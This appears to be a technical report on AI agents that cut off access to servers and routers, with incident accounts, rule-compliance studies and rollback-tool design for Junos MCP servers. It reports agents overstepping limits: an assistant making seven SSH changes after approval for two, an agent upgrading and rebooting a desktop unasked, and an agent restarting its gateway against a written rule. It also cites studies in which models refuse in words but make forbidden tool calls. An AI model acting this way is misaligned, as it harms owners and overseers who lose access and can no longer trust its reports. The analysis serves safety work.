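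After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare collected its engineering standards into short rules. AI reviewers now check all its code against them because, as the company puts it, "Rules without enforcement are suggestions". Any change that appears to break a rule needs further review by hand. Cloudflare believes the rules would have stopped both outages before the code was released. That is plausible, but the company wrote the rules with those two faults in mind, so its claim is weak evidence that the rules will catch new ones.

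## Reported cases of agents cutting off access

AI agents have also caused lockouts, mostly on machines that belong to one person. The fullest account is Rentier Digital's *My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, an undated post by a developer who rents a Linux server.

### An audit that turned into seven changes

The owner asked an AI assistant for a security and performance audit. The assistant read the SSH configuration, the accepted keys and the running processes, and reported seven problems in order of severity. The owner thought the report was solid and approved two fixes. One was to turn off X11 forwarding, an SSH feature that displays a remote program's windows on the user's screen. The other was to stop Ollama, a program that was using up the server's memory.

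In the next thirty seconds, the assistant did the following:

1. It barred root, the account with full control of the server, from logging in over SSH.
2. It emptied root's file of accepted keys.
3. It limited each connection to three login attempts.
4. It gave users 30 seconds to finish logging in, with the option `LoginGraceTime`.
5. It restricted logins to two accounts, with the option `AllowUsers`.
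6. It took away another account's ability to log in.
7. It restarted the SSH server.

The owner complains that the assistant made seven changes after approval for two, but neither of the approved fixes is on this list.

The fourth change caused the lockout. An SSH configuration file can contain a `Match` block, whose settings apply only to certain users. The block runs until the next `Match` line or the end of the file, so a line added at the bottom can end up inside it by accident. The assistant put `LoginGraceTime` inside a block for one user. SSH doesn't allow that, because the login countdown this option sets begins before the server knows who is logging in. When the assistant restarted SSH, the server rejected the file and didn't start, and new connections failed with "Connection refused". SSH does accept `AllowUsers` inside a `Match` block, though the owner also blames that line.

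The owner was locked out for about two hours and got back in through the hosting provider's console. They estimate that they lost an hour because they had never tested the console.

The assistant skipped three ordinary steps for changing SSH settings, and any one of them would probably have prevented or shortened the lockout.

| Skipped step | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Run `sshd -t` before the restart | Reported the misplaced line while SSH still worked |
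| Keep a second session open | Left a way to delete the line, since open sessions normally survive a restart of the SSH server |
| Schedule a job to restore the old file and restart SSH | Brought SSH back within minutes, without anyone's help |

The owner mentions the syntax test and the second session as precautions people already know about and skip, but doesn't mention a timer. Even reloading the SSH server instead of restarting it would probably have prevented the lockout, because on Debian and Ubuntu a reload runs the syntax test first and leaves the old server running if the test fails.

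But a syntax test would not have made the other changes safe. If the assistant had put `LoginGraceTime` in the right place, the server would have started with root logins barred and root's keys gone, and anyone who relied on logging in as root would have lost access. Only a new login would have revealed the problem. The scheduled job would also have needed a copy of root's key file.

The owner says the assistant took approval of the report as approval of every fix in it. They first call their instruction "Clear as it gets", but later blame themselves for never having said *only* those two items. They have since added a rule to the assistant's context file: "SSH / remote services: NEVER direct modification." They are confident the assistant won't repeat the mistake. A ban is easier to follow than a procedure, but this one also rules out the SSH change the owner wanted.

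### A desktop that no longer started

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had a similar experience in October 2024. He had written a small agent that let Anthropic's model Claude run commands on his laptop and read the results. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*, he says he asked the agent whether it could log in over SSH to his desktop computer, whose address he didn't know, then walked away and forgot about it.

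When Shlegeris came back ten minutes later, the agent had found the desktop, logged in and started upgrading its software, including the kernel, the core of the operating system. The upgrade finished, but the desktop was still using the old kernel, so the agent edited its boot settings. Shlegeris was "amused enough to just let it continue". The agent rebooted the desktop, which never started properly again.

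Shlegeris told The Register that he had expected the agent to find the computer and stop, according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*. But a commenter there quoted the agent's standing instructions, which included "you don't need to ask before installing software" and told it to carry on without the user's help whenever it could. The commenter added that when the agent logged in, the desktop displayed a notice that 227 updates were available. The agent's instructions therefore arguably allowed what it did, even though it went well beyond the request.

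### Agents that disconnected themselves

Several accounts from 2026 involve OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. Its *gateway* is a background process that connects the agent to chat apps and to the owner's devices. An agent that breaks its gateway can lose contact with the person who could repair it.

*how i took myself offline* (2026) is written in the voice of Moto, an agent at West AI Labs. At 02:01 on 26 March, Moto restarted its own gateway during a scheduled job, although a written rule said that only a person called Jason could do restarts. That morning the gateway got into a loop. Each new copy identified the one already running as a duplicate and killed it, and systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, started another. This happened about 60 times in 31 minutes, and the agent was offline for more than 40 minutes.

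The later events don't seem to depend on the 02:01 restart, which the post describes as the first domino. At 02:37 a nightly update installed 1,266 code changes, then failed to restart the gateway because it lacked administrator rights. The old program kept running until a copy with the new code started and tried to remove it.

The case is better evidence that a written rule can fail. West AI Labs responded by making the rule absolute, but it also let the nightly update restart services without a password. If the agent runs under the same account, it can now restart more services than before, and only the rule prohibits this.

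*my ai broke its own gateway* (2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 whose owner asked it to find out why the gateway was rejecting their devices. The agent deleted two of the records that pair devices with the gateway, one at a time, then changed how the gateway listened for connections and changed it back. None of this helped, and some of it made things worse. After 45 minutes it wiped all the pairing records, and every device reconnected in under a minute.

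The agent didn't cause the original fault. It is hard to tell how much access the agent removed, because the owner first describes the phone, laptop and web dashboard as all failing, but later writes that the second deletion raised the number of broken clients from one to two. The owner could still follow along through the chat app Telegram and realised early that the agent was wrong, but chose not to step in.

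*I Broke the Gateway (Twice)* describes another case from February 2026, in which an agent saved a setting that OpenClaw had rejected as invalid, restarted the gateway and stayed offline until its owner repaired the file. claudenews (2026), in *When your agent becomes the thing you need to debug*, discusses an agent that resumed its interrupted task each time its gateway came back up, which took the gateway down again. Restoring the old settings is not enough if the agent then resumes the task that broke them. Network controllers that resend a bad configuration cause the same problem.

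Reports about other agents are less detailed. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who gave an agent access to his production systems on Google Cloud and wrote that it "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network". In a GitHub post titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger complains about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was running a GPT-6 model on an Amazon server. Damage to systemd can stop SSH from starting, so this may have been a lockout, but that isn't confirmed.

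Agents can also cause a lockout without changing any settings. According to *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, guidance from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), an agent that can't connect over SSH usually treats the failure as temporary and tries again. After repeated failures, a program called sshguard blocks further connections, locking out both the agent and the user.

### Four possible explanations

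The remedy depends on why an agent locks its owner out. If the agent doesn't know a precaution, a context file could describe it. If it knows the precaution but doesn't notice that its own access is at stake, it may need a warning at the right moment, like the one ufw gives. If it exceeds its instructions, tighter permissions would help. If it has no way to wait and test, it needs a tool that does both.

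It is hard to tell from these records whether the agents acted out of ignorance. The misplaced `LoginGraceTime` line could reflect a gap in the assistant's knowledge of SSH, but it could also be a slip, since the assistant had just read the file and the owner thought its audit was professional. The pairing incident is stronger evidence of ignorance. Its owner thinks the agent kept editing individual records because it had never paired the devices from scratch and didn't know how quick that was. Neither owner reports asking the agent afterwards, in a fresh session, how to make the change safely, though a good answer would have counted against ignorance as the explanation.

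An agent might also know the precautions but not see that they apply to it. Barring root from SSH is standard security advice, and it locks out only someone who logs in as root. A checklist of such advice doesn't cover how the person applying it is connected. The assistant in the audit case made its changes so quickly that it may have been working through its own list of findings. But an agent that didn't know about syntax tests would have behaved the same way, so the speed doesn't show whether the assistant knew the precautions.

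Moto's post calls its failure a "visibility problem", because an agent inside a system can't see what the other programs there are about to do. That fits the nightly update but not the restart, because Moto could have followed the rule without predicting anything.

The records best support the view that agents exceed their instructions. The assistant made changes that its owner hadn't approved, Moto broke a written rule, and Shlegeris's agent carried on long after it had done what he asked. But this explains why an agent made a change, not why the change cut off access. The server's owner had approved turning off X11 forwarding, which also requires editing the SSH configuration and making the server load it. An assistant that kept to its two tasks could have made a similar mistake and caused the same lockout. In the pairing case, the agent was working on the problem its owner had given it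 but still made things worse.

In the audit case, the assistant had the means to guard against a lockout. It could run commands with full rights on the server, including `sshd -t`, which checks the SSH configuration immediately. It could also have tried a new login before finishing, or scheduled a job to restore the file.

The explanation is stronger for agents that depend on whatever they are restarting. An agent that has just taken down its own gateway may not be able to check the result or reverse it. *gateway-safety* (Smith and Rook, 2026) provides a script that does this for the agent. It checks the new configuration, saves the old one, restarts the gateway and restores the old settings if the gateway doesn't return a healthy status in time. OpenClaw's troubleshooting advice also includes validating the configuration before a restart. Shlegeris's agent had a harder problem, since only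 a reboot really tests new boot settings. It had no way into the desktop if the reboot failed, but it could have stopped and asked him first.

More than one explanation can apply to the same case. The assistant that audited the server, for example, exceeded its instructions, made an error and skipped the test that would have caught it. To separate the causes, an investigator would need a record of the agent's reasoning at the time, or a controlled test that changes one condition at a time.

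### How good the records are

| Case | Date | Model | Who describes it | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server audit | Undated | Not named | The owner | None published |
| Shlegeris's desktop | October 2024 | Claude | The owner and the press | Published |
| Pairing records | February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | The owner | A few quoted messages |
| Moto's gateway | March 2026 | Not named | The agent | A timeline only |

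Most of these cases rest on a single account that nobody else has checked. According to Moto's post, the 02:01 restart happened because it felt safe, but a model's later explanation of its behaviour is not a record of what led to it. Press reports can also add errors. Neowin wrote that Shlegeris had asked the agent to update some software, but the post it reproduces contains no such request.

Some of the writers also have something to promote. West AI Labs concludes that a person should approve every restart, and is building a product that enforces this. Rentier Digital uses the lockout to recommend a way to write prompts and to advertise a newsletter. These interests don't make the events less likely to have happened, but they may have influenced which cause each writer stressed.

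Like the outage reports, these few cases can't establish how often risky changes cause lockouts. The rate could be one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The model Shlegeris used is also more than two years old.

The accounts also do not show that agents are worse than people at avoiding lockouts. None of them compares an agent with a human administrator doing the same work, and the user who typed `ufw default deny` over SSH did so without help from an AI.

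## Experiments on whether agents apply safeguards they have read about

The assistant that locked its owner out of a rented server may or may not have known about `sshd -t`, and its owner's account can't settle the matter. A controlled experiment could, if it kept three questions apart:

1. Can the model state the precaution when someone asks?
2. Does it take the precaution when a context file tells it to?
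3. Does it take the precaution unprompted, while working on something else?

A model might explain `commit confirmed` perfectly in a chat and later still type a plain `commit` when changing the route it uses to reach a router. An operator could learn almost nothing from the chat answer about which command the model would use.

### What the network benchmarks measure

*NetConfArena* tests agents on emulated routers that run real vendor software. Its 96 task templates come from vendor manuals, tutorials and lab exercises, and each has five versions with different addresses and interface names. In one task, the agent must make all traffic for a certain address range enter a router through a particular port. The agent has up to 20 turns, in which it can read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics, wait, and submit its work. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves, and the agent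 must pass all of them.

The benchmark covers four models, each with and without extended reasoning, in 3,840 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning did best, passing 85.2% of its tasks. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, passed 4.6%, also without extended reasoning. None of the four comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest agents now in use would perform.

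The better agents checked their work. Not counting configuration reads and submissions, the DeepSeek models used more than half of their actions for diagnostics. In one published run, the agent noticed that a new filter had replaced an earlier one on the same port, so it removed the new filter and restored the earlier one. It could do this only because it still had access to the router.

The paper describes no way for an agent to lose that access, and none of its measures would record a lockout or a precaution. The tools also limit the precautions an agent can take. The action that applies commands enters configuration mode on the agent's behalf, so the agent has nowhere to type Cisco's `configure terminal revert timer`. Under the prompt's rules, diagnostic commands must not change a device's state, which seems to rule out `reload in 5`. Rollback procedures are outside the paper's scope.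 The paper acknowledges that a configuration could pass every test while breaking connections the task didn't mention, so an agent could cut off a management network and still get a full score.

*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* starts from networks that are already broken. It uses 231 scenarios, each with up to 754 routers and up to eight faults at once. The agent gets a list of requirements that the network no longer meets, such as "Router A must be able to reach this address range", and edits copies of the configuration files. A program called Batfish works out where traffic would go under the edited files.

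Suppose the agent fixes *F* of the broken requirements, leaves *U* broken, and breaks *R* that were working before. The two main scores are

fix score = *F* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

regression rate = *R* / (*F* + *U* + *R*).

If eight requirements are broken and the agent fixes six but breaks two others, its fix score is 6/10, or 60%, and its regression rate is 2/10, or 20%.

The paper reports that agents beat models working from a single prompt by 12% at restoring correct behaviour and by 17% at avoiding regressions, averaged over four models. GPT-5 mini's fix score rose from 33.9% to 45.2%, and its regression rate fell from 13.3% to 4.4%. The averages must be in percentage points, because an average relative gain in fix scores would be far above 12%. GPT-5 mini's gain of 11.3 points is a relative gain of a third, and the scores of the open models rose by as much as seven times.

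The verifier contributed nothing to those gains, because the agents in that comparison could look up files and edit them repeatedly but got no feedback from Batfish until they had submitted. A separate comparison on two of the models measured the effect of continued access to Batfish.

| Model | Verifier available during the repair | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
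| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Both models did less damage with the verifier. GPT-5 mini also repaired less, perhaps because the extra checks made it more cautious. These results support putting a check in the tool, but the published prompt also includes an instruction to verify work before submitting, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instruction.

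The agents edited copies of files, so they could not lock anyone out. They also had a rollback command that undid every edit since the last successful verification and worked however badly they had broken the simulated network. "Safety" in this study means that working traffic keeps flowing. A rule that blocked an engineer's SSH connection would count as a regression only if one of the listed requirements covered that connection.

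*NetAgentBench* (2026) comes a little closer to the problem, with an example of a configuration that is correct once finished but can do harm while it is being applied. An agent turns off routing messages on every port of a router, then turns them back on for the one port that needs them. This is harmless on a new router, but if the agent repeats the commands on a working router, the link may drop briefly between the two steps. An agent connected over that link might lose contact before it could send the second command.

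*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes a way to score rollbacks. In its worked example, a tester makes 40 trial changes, of which 20 are harmful. If the system rolls back 18 of the harmful changes and 2 of the harmless ones, it has caught 90% of the harmful changes with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Reporting only that it rolled back half of all changes would hide both rates. But the score covers only what happens after a change has gone wrong, so an agent that never set a timer could still score well, as long as the test left it able to reach the device.

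No published test appears to check whether an agent sets a rollback timer before making a change that could affect its own access. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of rules and risks.

### Knowing a precaution and acting on it

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes between knowing about a risk in general, recognising it in a particular situation, and acting safely. The models it tested were worse at recognising risks than at knowing about them, and worse still at acting safely. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt more than doubled the pass rate on tests of safe action, from 18.3% to 55.2% for Claude 3.5 and from 18.6% to 49.1% for GPT-4, but both models still failed about half the tests. Developers have long since replaced both models, so the exact rates are out of date.

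In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared newer models' written replies with their tool calls. They gave six models tools for reading sensitive records and used prompts designed to persuade them to misuse those tools. In some runs, a model made the forbidden call and then refused the request in its final reply, which would not undo the call if it had changed a firewall.

When the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, the share of runs with no forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With this stricter prompt, there were still 219 runs, about 5%, in which the models said they would not take an action but took it anyway.

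Cartagena and Teixeira also tried blocking the forbidden calls. The models attempted them about as often as before, so blocking protected the records but didn't make the models noticeably more careful. In one run, a model recognised that the request was an attempt to manipulate it, but went ahead because it assumed the tools had their own access controls. The tools did have them in that run, but the same calls would have succeeded in the runs without blocking. An agent could similarly rely on a rollback timer that its tool doesn't have.

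*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) investigates the cause by altering the internal activity linked to a model's judgement of whether an action is allowed. This strongly changed what the model said about the action but had a much weaker effect on whether it preferred to take it. The safety information was still present in the model when it chose what to do. This suggests that a model can, in some sense, have a precaution in mind and still choose its command on other grounds.

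These two papers study actions that a policy forbids. Forgetting to set a rollback timer is an omission, and usually nobody is pushing the agent to forget. The studies give good reason to doubt that a quiz shows how an agent will behave, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents forget timers.

### The case for writing it down

Juniper has published advice on the written approach. *Managing Junos Devices with Context-File and JMCP Server* (Graf, 2026) explains how to write context files for agents that manage Junos routers through Juniper's MCP server.

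One advantage of this approach is that an engineer can write the file in plain English in an afternoon, without programming, and share it with colleagues. The same text works with any model or tool that can load it. It can also describe judgements that a vendor would find hard to build into a device. In his sample file, Graf explains that when two routers' versions of the same routing information differ by one, it may only mean that an update is still spreading, so the agent should wait and check again before raising the alarm. A written rule could also deal with unusual equipment, for example by having the agent schedule a reload on the old switches that have no confirmed commit.

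Graf reports that the best models consistently followed the rules in such files through long sessions, but gives no figures. The post's sample guardrails forbid the agent to modify router configurations. For early trials, the post recommends supplementing these written rules by giving the agent read-only credentials and perhaps removing the tool that commits changes.

Graf's post doesn't mention confirmed commit, but its advice to keep context files short by leaving out what the model already knows could mislead engineers. An engineer might ask the model how to change a remote router safely, get a correct answer about `commit confirmed`, and leave the command out of her file without checking whether the model uses it when making changes. Graf's other guideline, to include extra material only when it measurably improves reliability, is better, but someone has to measure the effect.

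### How often agents follow written rules

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents follow a written rule. They added one rule to the context files of 86 programming tasks, requiring the agent to put a certain comment under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They wrote the rule in four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

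| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The rule was trivial to carry out, but even at its best Opus 5 broke it in more than a fifth of sessions. The two Claude models ran in one agent program and the other two in another, so the low scores on the right may be partly due to the program. Each style also had only one wording, so a particular sentence could account for some of the differences.

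The conditional version matters most here because rules about lockout are naturally written that way, as in "If a change could cut off your access, set a rollback timer first." Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook such rules because they first have to judge whether the condition applies. An agent can easily recognise that it is editing a function, but recognising that a change could cut off its own access is much harder, since the same command can be safe at the machine's own keyboard and dangerous over SSH. A direct rule such as "Apply every change with `commit confirmed 5`" removes the need for that judgement but adds a step to harmless changes.

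Rearranging the configuration file may not make agents more likely to comply. According to Tsuchida and colleagues, the earlier experiment *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the file's length and structure, the rule's position and the presence of conflicting rules, and found that none of these changed how often agents complied.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,053 instructions from developers' context files in real projects, using scripts to check whether agents' later code changes followed them. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%, and the average compliance rate was 59.8%. A quarter of the instructions had only one relevant code change and so could score only 0% or 100%, which makes the split look sharper than it is. In a manual check of 94 of the scripts, only 71%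 tested the instruction correctly.

Instructions about the development process, the category most like an operational precaution, averaged 34.0%. That average is based on only 50 instructions, and the gap was no longer statistically significant when Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with little evidence. They also had to discard many instructions about how to work, rather than what to produce, because these leave no trace in the finished files. Likewise, if an agent sets a rollback timer and then confirms the change, the final configuration looks the same as if it had never set one, so a researcher needs the full record of commands to tell the difference.

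*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from open-source projects that have rules for AI contributors. Some projects require contributors to run certain checks before submitting. The table shows how often the agents ran at least one of these checks.

| Agent's model | No reminder | Rule quoted in the context file | After one message naming the broken rule |
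|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 46% | 97% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 90% |

Quoting the rule made almost no difference (about 25 runs per figure). Telling the agent afterwards that it had broken the rule worked nearly every time. That is fine for code, because the agent can go back and run the checks. After a lockout, the message would be too late, so any such check on a risky network change has to happen before the change takes effect.

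Quoting the written rule worked better for a different rule, which asks contributors to disclose that they used AI. It raised Sonnet's compliance from 37% to 77% and GPT-5.5's from 40% to 76%. Agents complied least with rules that told them to hold back. Without a reminder, no agent declined to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions, and none left a step reserved for humans to a person, though there were only nine or ten valid runs per agent for that last rule. These rules conflicted with what the user had asked for. An agent that has a job to finish and a rule to ask before touching SSH faces the same conflict.

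The agents also rarely looked for rules, opening the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs without a reminder (3.5%). An agent probably won't read a procedure for avoiding lockouts on a company wiki unless its software loads the page automatically.

Written rules can also do harm. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file with two rules that turned out to conflict. One required them to add a safeguard against duplicate requests, and the other required them to do exactly what the task asked. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the safeguard rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex's failures come from four small projects, each run once, so they may not be typical. But a network team's file could contain a similar conflict if it required an agent to wait and test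 before confirming a change, and elsewhere required it to finish without delay.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) directly compares written rules with enforced ones. It turns the rules in context files into programs that check an agent's commands and code, block forbidden commands and return an error explaining why. Over 300 programming tasks, compliance was 88.3% with these checks, 67.0% when the agent had only the prompt, and 50.3% when a model reviewed the work against the rules. This is the best available evidence that enforcing a rule works better than only writing it down, although the rules covered coding conventions and build commands.

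### An experiment that would answer the question

Nobody needs new technology to test the same thing for lockouts. The simplest design gives agents identical tasks under four conditions.

| | Ordinary tool | Tool that rolls back by default |
|---|---|---|
| **No reminder** | The agent's own habits | The tool alone |
| **Written reminder** | The text alone | Both together |

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) already compares agents that reach a network through different interfaces, so varying the tool while keeping the tasks the same is practical.

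The agent should manage emulated routers and servers over a connection that its own changes can break, while the researchers keep a separate console. The tasks shouldn't mention access. They might include adding a VLAN to a link, tightening the login rules on a server or changing a route, along with some harmless jobs such as setting a hostname. The conditions without a reminder should still include a context file of the same length on an unrelated subject, as in Dhuri's study, so that any difference comes from the reminder rather than from having a file.

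Some of the tasks need a trap, because a careful agent may seldom make a mistake on an easy task, leaving too few lockouts to compare. The researchers could leave a `Match` block at the end of an SSH configuration file, or block the new port with a second firewall in front of the server. A sensible-looking change would then cut the agent off, and whether it got back in would depend on its precautions.

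Four measurements cover most of what an operator would want to know:

- **Lockouts.** A separate program tries to log in over a new connection after each change and again at the end of the run. Researchers should count the lockouts that a timer reversed separately from those that lasted.
- **Timers armed.** A rollback timer, scheduled reload or restore job must be running before the first self-affecting command. With the default-rollback tool this will be true in every run, so the figure is informative only for the ordinary tool.
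- **New-connection tests.** The agent must log in again after the change and before it confirms. Another command through the old session doesn't count, and neither does a second login that shares the old connection.
- **Wrong confirmations.** The agent confirms a change at a moment when a new login would fail.

The last of these is the main test of the default-rollback tool, because an agent that always confirms immediately gets very little protection from the timer. The researchers should also count good changes lost because the agent forgot to confirm, since an operator who keeps losing work will turn the feature off.

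The researchers should also ask each model, in a fresh session, how to make the same changes safely. If a model answers correctly but rarely arms a timer during the runs, it isn't failing for lack of knowledge. If it then arms one nearly every time it gets the written reminder, the reminder may be enough for that model. If the reminder still reduces wrong confirmations when the tool rolls back by default, operators have a reason to use both the reminder and the default rollback.

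### How many runs it would take

An agent that gets through 100 risky changes without a lockout sounds safe. To see how much this proves, suppose its true lockout rate is *p* and the runs are independent. The chance of no lockouts in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

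*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 100 runs, the limit is about 3%. An agent that locks itself out 3% of the time would still complete 100 runs without a lockout about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). An operator who let it make 1,000 such changes a year could expect 30 lockouts. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a lockout to lower the limit to 0.1%.

For a result of 0 in 30, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10%. Yang and colleagues give 11.6% because they used a two-sided interval, which is stricter. The same method gives a limit of 3.6% for 0 in 100.

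The runs also have to be different enough. Researchers learn less from running each of ten tasks ten times than from running 100 separate tasks, because an agent that handles a task well once will probably do so again. If results within a task have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction divides the 100 runs by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 36 independent runs and a limit of roughly 8%.

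A small study could show whether a written reminder changes what agents do, but showing that it prevents lockouts would probably take many more runs. Suppose the reminder cuts lockouts from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 430 independent runs in each condition. The effect on timer use is likely to be larger, which would make it much easier to detect. If the reminder raised the share of runs with a timer from 20% to 70%, about a dozen runs per condition would give the same chance of detecting the change.

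The experiment would cost a modest amount. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, GPT-5 mini cost at most about nine cents per task with a budget of 30 steps. At that price, four conditions of 430 runs each would cost about $155 per model, plus the cost of the emulated network. A stronger model would cost more.

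## Building the safeguard into the tools agents use

An engineer who wants an agent to manage Juniper routers can already choose between a tool that makes changes permanent at once and one that lets the router undo them unless a check succeeds. Both tools belong to MCP servers. The agent sends a request to the server, which holds the credentials, logs in to the router and makes the change.

### Two MCP servers for the same routers

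Juniper publishes the official server. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has a copy of Juniper's source code, in which the tool for changing settings, `load_and_commit_config`, takes four steps:

1. Lock the draft configuration so that nobody else can edit it.
2. Load the settings that the agent wrote.
3. Compare the draft with the running configuration, and stop if nothing would change.
4. Commit the draft, remove the lock and show the agent the differences.

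The commit is final, and the tool has no option for a confirmed commit, so an agent can't ask for one even if it knows about `commit confirmed` or its context file requires it. The tool's `timeout` option only limits how long the server waits for the router to reply. Another tool runs operational commands, but on Junos these don't include committing a configuration.

That copy of the code is older than the project's current documentation. Juniper's *Junos MCP Server* describes two newer safeguards but doesn't mention confirmed commit. That omission is good but not conclusive evidence that the current code still lacks it.

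The newer safeguards are lists of blocked patterns. If any line the agent submits matches a pattern in the file `block.cfg`, the tool rejects the whole request before loading it. A second file, `block.cmd`, does the same for commands such as reboots. The patterns also match abbreviations, so a pattern for `set system root-authentication` also blocks `set sys root-auth`.

The example patterns protect the credentials of root and local users, which would prevent some lockouts, but they don't cover firewall filters, routes or interface addresses. An operator could add patterns for these, but then the agent couldn't do ordinary work on them, because a pattern can't distinguish a filter that admits the operator from one that locks her out.

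Juniper also tells users to review every configuration before they allow the tool to run. Glama's *CLAUDE.md*, a copy of the project's notes for coding agents, marks as critical the fact that the tool commits changes automatically. The reviewer has to judge the lines the agent proposes, because this tool shows the router's own comparison of the old and new configurations only after the commit. A separate tool for configuration templates can show that comparison before the commit if the agent asks for a dry run.

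A developer known as shigechika maintains an independent server, junos-mcp. Its tool for changes, `push_config`, does a dry run by default, so the agent has to set `dry_run=False` before anything happens to the router. The full sequence, according to shigechika, in *push_config*, is:

1. Lock the draft, load the settings and show the differences.
2. Check the draft for errors.
3. Make a confirmed commit, with a one-minute timer by default.
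4. Run a health check.
5. If it passes, send the confirming commit and remove the lock. If it fails, leave the change unconfirmed so that the router rolls it back.

The agent doesn't have to know about any of this. Juniper's official server is stricter in other respects, since it has block lists. The documentation for shigechika's independent server, *junos-mcp*, describes no list of blocked commands, and the tools meant for `show` commands accept operational commands in general. An operator could reasonably want Juniper's block lists and the independent server's timer in the same tool.

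The project's 133 automated tests don't establish that the timer works on a real router, because they use a stand-in for the library that communicates with Junos. A separate test runs on live devices but is written to skip `push_config`. Netplan also had automated tests, and its rollback still failed on working systems. Anyone adopting junos-mcp should make a harmless change on a spare router, withhold the confirmation and check whether the old setting returns.

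### One bad change under each design

Suppose the administrators and the MCP server all connect from addresses beginning 10.0.5, and someone asks an agent to limit management logins to those addresses. The agent mistakenly writes a filter that allows management traffic only from addresses beginning 10.5.0. The filter is valid Junos, and none of Juniper's example patterns matches it. An ordinary Junos filter doesn't track open connections, so this one cuts off existing sessions as well as new ones.

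With the official server, the router applies the filter and everyone loses access. If the router's reply gets through first, the agent learns that the commit succeeded. Otherwise, the server waits for up to six minutes by default, tries to discard the draft over the dead connection, ignores the resulting error, and returns a message beginning "Failed to load/commit configuration". The filter is still active and someone has to remove it from a console, but the agent would naturally conclude from the message that nothing had changed.

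With junos-mcp, the agent first gets a dry run showing the router's comparison, where the transposed digits are easy to miss. The agent then calls the tool again with `dry_run=False`. The draft passes the error check and the router applies it. The health check gets no reply, so the tool doesn't confirm the change, and the router restores the old configuration after a minute. The agent can see the failure, find the typing error and try again.

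Here the independent server limits the interruption to one minute and avoids a trip to the console, but only if the health check fails when it should.

### What the default health check can miss

The default check requests the router's uptime over the NETCONF session the tool already has open. In version 0.11.0, shigechika replaced the earlier broadcast ping with this check, which prevents some needless rollbacks because it doesn't depend on the router answering pings. However, a reply over the existing session doesn't show that anyone can log in again.

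If the agent deletes the key for the tool's own account, the open session keeps working, so the uptime request succeeds and the tool confirms the change within seconds. The problem appears only when the server next has to log in. The table compares the default check with two alternatives.

| Fault | Request over the old session | New login by the tool | New login from an administrator's machine |
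|---|---|---|---|
| A filter drops all management traffic | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The tool's account loses its key | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it, if the test uses another account |
| A filter admits only the tool's address | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Users lose their traffic but management still works | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the test includes user traffic |
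| A route disappears two minutes later | Misses it | Misses it, unless the tool waits | Misses it, unless the test waits |

If an agent runs a harmless command after the change to make up for the weak check, that command may travel over the session opened before the change, because both servers keep connections open and reuse them. By default, junos-mcp drops a connection after 60 seconds without use and the official server after 300. Turning off reuse makes the agent's next command a better test, but `push_config` has already confirmed the change by the time that command runs.

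Operators can supply their own checks. The tool tries them in order and passes the change if *any* of them succeeds. Suppose an operator wants to make sure the router can still reach a login server, so she adds a ping to the list. If the ping fails, the uptime request already on the list can still pass the change, so she has to remove that request for the ping to count. Most other commands pass as long as they run without an error, even if their output lists every neighbouring router as disconnected.

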